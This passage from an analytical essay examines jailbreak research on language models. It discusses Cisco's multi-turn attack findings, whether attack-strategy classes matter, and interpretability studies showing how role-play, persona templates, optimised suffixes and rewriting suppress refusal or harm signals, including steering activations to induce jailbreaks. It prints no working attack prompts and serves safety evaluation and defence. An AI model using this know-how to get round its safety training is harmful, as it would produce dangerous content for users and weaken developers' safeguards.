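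An earlier Cisco study, which Cybersecurity Dive dates to November 2025, found eight open-weight models two to ten times as vulnerable to attacks over several turns as to single-turn attacks. Conley and Chang write that the pattern holds in closed models too. It does for most of the closed models in the table, but all three Nova models are exceptions.

Cisco sells security products for AI systems, and the report recommends practices that would create demand for them. It advises buyers to ask vendors for multi-turn results or commission their own tests, and it promotes Cisco's taxonomy and leaderboard. Cisco's commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the measurements, but an outside group would need the prompts and labels to check them.

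### Do the strategies matter?

Cisco also sorted its conversations by strategy and reported results for five: role-play, ambiguous context, reframing after a refusal, splitting up the request, and gradual escalation. Average success ranged from 20.0% for escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

Conley and Chang take the second figure as proof that developers must report results by strategy. But the best and worst models were already 80 points apart with all the strategies combined. If Grok 4.1 Fast were the worst model by that margin on every strategy, the labels would add nothing. They do note that Grok, with reasoning off, was consistently vulnerable to all five strategies.

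The labels would be useful if the ranking of models changed from one strategy to the next. Conley and Chang chart the scores for each model and strategy, and they mention "material variation across strategy families" among the more resistant models. This is a better argument for the labels, but they don't test whether the variation exceeds what chance would produce with fewer than a hundred attacks for each pairing of model and strategy.

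By comparison, turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn rate. A tester who reported the strategy but not the reasoning setting would have left out the more important fact.

### The case for a narrow test

MLCommons restricts its benchmark to single prompts with one dominant mechanism, which makes failures easier to diagnose and models easier to compare. A developer whose model fails on a plain role-play knows what to look at, but nobody can say what caused a failure in the ninth turn of a conversation that involved flattery, a story and a code. A fixed prompt gives every model the same test. An attacker who adapts will have quite different conversations with an evasive model and a talkative one, and may do better the following year simply because the attacker has improved.

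Amy Chang puts the objection most bluntly. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) quotes her as saying that single-turn benchmarks use "scenarios that attackers don't use". That goes too far as a claim about single-turn attacks. Every WildTeaming prompt was a single message from an ordinary user, and every one got a harmful answer from a lightly trained model. An attacker who has one of the 448 attacks on Grok also has little need for a long conversation.

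The objection is much stronger for single techniques. Those prompts often mixed techniques, as did the Sapienza students' conversations. Attackers do send single prompts, but they don't seem to keep to one technique in each. A benchmark that excludes mixed prompts therefore leaves out a large part of what people try.

FAR.AI's random attacks show that an evaluation can combine techniques and still measure the effect of each, which also weakens clean attribution as a defence of testing class by class. You can't tell from a single attack which technique mattered, but a thousand attacks together give an average effect for each technique. This requires fixed prompts and random assignment, and MLCommons could do both.

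Testing attacks in pairs also needn't take much more work. The 11 attacks in version 1.0 make 55 pairs. Running each pair on 24 seeds and eight models would take 10,560 responses, a little under half as many as the benchmark already collected. Some pairs wouldn't make sense, and 24 seeds would give only a rough rate for any one pair and model. But the data would be enough to show whether scores on single attacks predict scores on pairs.

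MLCommons could use the same data to test its categories in a new way. If two categories correspond to different weaknesses, an attack from one should add more when combined with an attack from the other than when combined with another attack from its own category. If it adds the same amount either way, the categories probably don't mark separate weaknesses.

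## Experiments inside models: do the classes match what happens there?

Benchmark scores can show that two attacks succeed on the same models, but not whether they succeed for the same reason. With an open-weight model, researchers can investigate the reason more directly by recording the model's internal computations as it processes each prompt. If all the attacks in a class change those computations in the same way, the attacks share an effect inside the model as well as a feature of their prompts.

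### Activations and probes

A language model splits a prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each token's list using information from earlier tokens. These numbers are called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each token. The last token's list can include information from the whole prompt, and the model uses it to produce the first token of its answer.

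Nobody can make sense of 4,096 numbers by eye, so researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Suppose they send the library chatbot 1,000 story prompts asking how the novel ends. For each one, they record the activations at the last token and whether the chatbot gave the ending away. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

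$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, the probe learns *w* and *b* from the examples, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. A non-linear probe can also detect combinations of activations, such as one that matters only when another is high.

If the probe correctly predicts whether new story prompts will work, the activations contain information about the outcome. The researchers can then try the same probe on requests in Morse code. If it still predicts well, stories and Morse code probably change something in common inside the model. If it does no better than guessing, the two may work through different internal mechanisms, or the probe may have learned something about stories that has nothing to do with why they work.

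### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, ran this test on a large scale, applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests from the WildTeaming project. The methods include personas, required openings, misspellings, Base64 and optimised suffixes. They report 10,800 attempts, which is 300 more than 35 times 300. The extra 300 may be the requests with no attack, which also appear in the paper's charts. A few of the 35 methods are weakened versions of attacks that Wei and colleagues had used as controls, such as one that changes the required opening to "Hello!".

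Five open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters answered the prompts, and an automated judge labeled the answers. The attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B and 35.9% on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training.

Kirch and colleagues then trained a linear probe and two non-linear ones to predict success from the last token's activations, averaged over all layers. They first tested the probes on new prompts from attacks the probes had trained on. They also took the ten most successful attacks and left out one at a time, to see whether a probe trained without an attack could predict its results. The ranges in this table cover the three kinds of probe:

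| Model | Accuracy on known attacks | Average accuracy on held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Guessing would score 50% on the known attacks, where successes and failures were equally common. The non-linear probes didn't solve the problem, since the linear probe did best on held-out attacks in three of the five models.

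Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt's representation, and that no single feature explains them all. They accept that there might be a universal feature their probes couldn't detect.

### Other reasons a probe might fail

A probe can predict success by recognising which attack was used, without learning anything about why attacks succeed. Suppose one attack works on 90% of 300 requests and another works on 10% of them. Half the 600 attempts succeed, so the data are balanced, but a probe that only recognises the attack will be right 90% of the time. Recognising those two attacks would not help it predict whether a held-out attack succeeds. Kirch and colleagues describe balancing successes and failures overall, which does not prevent this problem. They would need equal numbers of successes and failures within each attack.

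Other research suggests that probes do rely on shortcuts of this kind. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes that separate malicious requests from benign ones. In one set of tests, accuracy was at least 99% on the original malicious prompts but only 18–37% on cleaned versions, because the probes had relied on phrasing and trigger words. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that activations separate jailbreaks from benign prompts very well in several model families, but a probe can do this without being able to predict which jailbreaks will succeed.

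The held-out scores have a second problem. Each held-out attack seems to have kept its natural success rate, because the paper lists 300 prompts, the full number of requests, for nearly all of them. The best attack on Gemma succeeded only 35% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been right at least 65% of the time, which is higher than the average accuracy of any of the three probes. The probes were trained on data in which half the attempts succeeded, so they may have predicted success too often.

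The same tendency would have produced a high score on Ministral, where the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The better results there may therefore reflect high success rates rather than a mechanism that the attacks share. A fairer measure would be how often the probe ranks a successful prompt above a failed one from the same attack, because that doesn't depend on the overall success rate.

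Even taken at face value, these results provide little evidence about classes. Kirch and colleagues held out single attacks, and the training data could contain attacks very similar to the missing one. If a probe fails despite training on similar attacks, the failure is evidence against the class as well as against a universal mechanism. A direct test would train one probe on attacks from the same class as the held-out attack and another on equally many attacks from other classes. If the first probe did no better on the held-out attack, the class label would not help predict what happens inside the model.

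### Changing the activations

A probe only finds a correlation, so Kirch and colleagues also tested whether the features they found affect the models' behaviour. They sent the models 100 harmful requests with no attack and altered the activations in the middle layer while each model wrote its answer. For the linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weights. For a non-linear probe, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's prediction moved towards success or failure. They chose strengths for these changes that barely affected the models' scores on a general knowledge test.

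With no change, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. Pushing towards success with one of the non-linear probes raised compliance to 41.0%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 4.8%. The linear probe had a smaller effect, raising compliance to 27.8% and lowering it to 15.2%. The strongest actual jailbreak reached 49.4%.

This is good evidence that the probes found something that affects compliance, but weaker evidence that it has to be non-linear. When the probes were trained on the middle layer alone, and knowledge scores were not required to stay high, the linear probe raised compliance to 33.4% and lowered it to 13.2%, compared with 22.0% and 16.2% for the non-linear probe.

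The experiment also doesn't show that each attack has its own mechanism, because these probes were trained on all the attacks together. If anything, it suggests that data pooled from many attacks contain a common feature that can change a model's answer to a plain request.

### One attack's vector against another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery had already reported such a common feature in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024). They studied 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four models that are now old: two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

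For each type of jailbreak *j*, they measured how the activations at the end of the prompt changed when they added the jailbreak to a request, and averaged over the set of requests *D*:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\left(a_i^{\text{jailbreak}} - a_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

The result is a "jailbreak vector", a direction in which that jailbreak tends to shift the model's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

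They then took only jailbreaks that had worked, so the success rate started at 100%, and subtracted a vector from the activations as the model answered. Subtracting a jailbreak vector cut the average success rate to between 0% and 14%, whichever type of jailbreak the vector came from. A random vector of the same length reduced it only to 57–71%, sometimes just by garbling the answer. The effect transferred even between readable role-plays and the meaningless strings of GCG, and between attacks that Wei and colleagues had attributed to competing objectives and those they had attributed to mismatched generalisation.

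Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests produced jailbreaks 27–93% of the time, compared with 0–19% for a random vector.

This is strong evidence that these attacks overlap, but not that they work in the same way from start to finish. Subtracting any of the vectors might make the model more likely to refuse requests in general. The subtraction tests used only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the model would also have started refusing harmless ones. The vectors may overlap partly because most jailbreaks surround a request with extra instructions. A harmless wrapper of similar length would have been a useful comparison.

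Ball and colleagues also left out Base64 and ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. Kirch and colleagues included both, but neither was successful enough to be among their ten held-out attacks. So neither experiment shows whether an encoded request works in the same way as a role-play.

The overlap seems to extend across kinds of harm. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) took a small model that handles images and text and estimated a separate jailbreak direction from requests about each of five kinds of harm. Each direction also helped defend the model against the other four kinds. But the test compared kinds of harm, so it doesn't show whether different attacks share a direction.

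### Can both results be true?

Kirch and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to Ball and colleagues' view, but the two groups asked different questions. Ball and colleagues asked what a jailbreak does to the activations on average and whether reversing that effect restores refusal, while Kirch and colleagues asked which attempts succeed.

A simple model shows how the answers can differ. Suppose each jailbreak vector is the sum of a part *c* that all attacks share and a part *u* that belongs to one attack. If the separate parts are equally long and all at right angles to one another and to *c*, the cosine similarity between two attacks is

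$$\frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2+|u|^2}$$

A similarity of 0.5, typical of Ball and colleagues' results, would mean that *c* and *u* are equally long. Subtracting the story vector from a prompt that uses a dictated opening would then give

$$(c+u_{\text{opening}})-(c+u_{\text{story}})=u_{\text{opening}}-u_{\text{story}}$$

Removing the shared part makes the chatbot refuse again if that part was suppressing the refusal. But a probe trained on stories could have based its predictions on the story part, which a prompt with a dictated opening doesn't contain. The same attacks would then produce both the transfer that Ball and colleagues found and the failures that Kirch and colleagues found.

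The results conflict with the stronger claim that the shared part alone determines whether an attack succeeds. If it did, a probe trained on nine attacks should have learned to use that part to predict whether the tenth would succeed, but the held-out scores were low. This is only moderate evidence, because the probes could have relied on shortcuts instead.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Researchers earlier traced refusal to a direction in activation space. Removing this direction stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a second direction, which tracks whether the request is harmful.

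Activations at the last token of the user's text mainly reflect whether the request is harmful. The software then adds a few standard tokens to mark the start of the model's turn, and activations at those tokens mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. When the researchers removed these tokens, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

To check that the harm and refusal directions do different things, they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

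This matters for Ball and colleagues' vectors, which come from the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues argue that jailbreaks may look like harmless requests there simply because the model has accepted both. Ball and colleagues had also suggested that jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful, but they may have measured mostly refusal. Their own results fit this. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, the apparent drop in harmfulness was smaller in three of the four models. The size of the drop also didn't match how often attacks succeeded. On Qwen, a persona attack succeeded 97% of the time, though it changed the apparent harmfulness relatively little.

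Attacks differ in how they affect the harm and refusal signals when the two are separated. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion sometimes made the model treat a harmful request as harmless. Optimised suffixes and jailbreak templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, often leaving the harm signal high.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared one attack from each of three classes. This is what they found on Llama 3.1 8B, with similar patterns on Qwen 2.5 7B:

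| Attack | Change to the prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Adds a persona | High | Low | Both strong |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Low | High | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Puts the request into code | Low | Low | Both moderate |

DAN matches Zhao and colleagues' result for templates, and PAIR's low harm signal matches their result for persuasion. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), which describes a tool for inspecting a model's neurons, an expert using the tool similarly concluded that some families of attack share a route, while rewritten instructions take another. TAP, a close relative of PAIR, had a distinct pattern. This is one person's reading, but PAIR and TAP also had similar success rates in JailbreakRadar.

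The jailbreaks in PAIR's row succeeded despite a high refusal signal, which shouldn't happen if a high signal is enough to make the model refuse. Either the signal measures refusal imperfectly for rewritten prompts, or refusal also requires the harm signal. The harm signal may be low simply because rewriting can make a request milder, in which case the model would be right to treat it as less harmful.

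### Do different routes need different repairs?

Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector. It should do well against attacks that leave the signal intact and badly against attacks that weaken it. The table shows how many successful jailbreaks it caught:

| Model | Optimised suffixes | Templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
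| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

On the two Llama models, the internal signals predicted quite well which attacks the defence would find hardest to catch. On Qwen2, templates were the hardest to catch, so a defence that covers a class on one model may miss half of it on another. The persuasion figures are also uncertain because Zhao and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, which could include harmless answers.

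Chua and colleagues' defence suggests that a single defence can still work against several kinds of attack. They trained models so that harmful content activates both signals together, before and during the answer. Across four attacks, this cut the average success rate by a factor of 4.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8 on Qwen 2.5 7B. They report that the trained models refused fewer harmless requests than the originals. DAN and PAIR showed opposite patterns of activation before training, but afterwards both activated the two signals, much as plain harmful requests do. A developer using this defence would have less reason to treat personas and rewriting as separate problems.

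### Role-play, piece by piece

The most careful causal work covers only one class, role-play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four role-play wrappers and tested them on models from three families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both in the same wrapper. This pairing avoids the main weakness of the probe experiments, because the wrapper's style can't explain a difference in activations between the two requests.

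They call the average difference between harmful and harmless requests *r* without role-play and δ with it, and measure how much of the original difference survives:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{|r|^2}$$

A score near 1 means the distinction is as strong as before, and a score near 0 means it has largely gone. When role-play got past a refusal, the distinction stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer begins. Role-play prompts that followed an automated method from earlier research showed a similar pattern. This is some evidence that attacks in this class share an internal effect.

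To test whether the effect matters, they divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a closing set of instructions, and tried all eight combinations. They then reversed the change that a part had caused in the activations at the start of the answer. Reversing selected changes restored refusal, including on requests they hadn't used to choose the changes.

The effect of a part depended on which others were present, and one that did little alone could become influential in combination. This is the problem of combined attacks on a smaller scale, because even an ordinary role-play contains several manipulations. Two role-play prompts could rely on different parts, so removing the persona might stop one but not the other.

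### Fewer classes, or different ones?

If most attacks ended up suppressing the same refusal signal, each class would be less likely to need its own repair, so developers working on repairs would need few classes, perhaps only one. Testers would still want varied prompts, since an encoded request might get past a filter that would stop a role-play, even if both had the same effect on the model.

If there are several routes, it would make sense to group attacks by their internal effect, and these groups might differ considerably from the MLCommons families. Personas and optimised suffixes both seem to suppress refusal while often leaving the harm signal high, but the taxonomy that Maple and colleagues use puts personas in Overt Carriers and suffixes in Perturbation. Persuasion and PAIR might belong together because both can lower the harm signal, and CodeAttack might need a third group.

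The evidence best fits a result between these two outcomes, in which attacks differ in whether the model recognises the harm but mostly overlap in their effect on refusal. The proposed groups are still tentative because Chua and colleagues tested only one attack from each class. Showing whether attacks differ more between classes than within them would require measuring several attacks from each class in the same models.

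Internal classes would also be awkward to use in a public benchmark. The right class might depend on the model, as with the story in Morse code, so a labeller couldn't tell it from the prompt alone. A developer who can measure activations could usefully add an internal label to the prompt label if it improves predictions of failures on new attacks.

### From small open models to deployed ones

Most of these experiments used models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues extended theirs to models with 70 and 72 billion, and report that the harm and refusal directions carry over. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that each class of attack affects those directions in larger models the same way it does in smaller ones.

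Reasoning models are also harder to study because they write out intermediate steps before answering, so a measurement at the end of the prompt could miss a decision made hundreds of words later. Chowdhury and colleagues cite research in which models complied with harmful role-plays despite noting the risk in their reasoning. This resembles the pattern in smaller models, where recognising harm doesn't guarantee a refusal, but the evidence comes from the models' written text rather than their activations.

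The interventions show more than correlation. If pushing activations in some direction makes a model refuse, that direction can affect refusal. But this doesn't show that a particular jailbreak works by pushing activations the opposite way. Chowdhury and colleagues come closest to showing that, because they reversed changes that parts of the attack had caused.

Outsiders can't run these tests on closed models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because the companies don't release the activations. A separate filter may also stop many attacks on those systems, and an experiment on the model alone wouldn't detect this. The companies could run the tests themselves and publish the results by attack class without releasing the models or the prompts.
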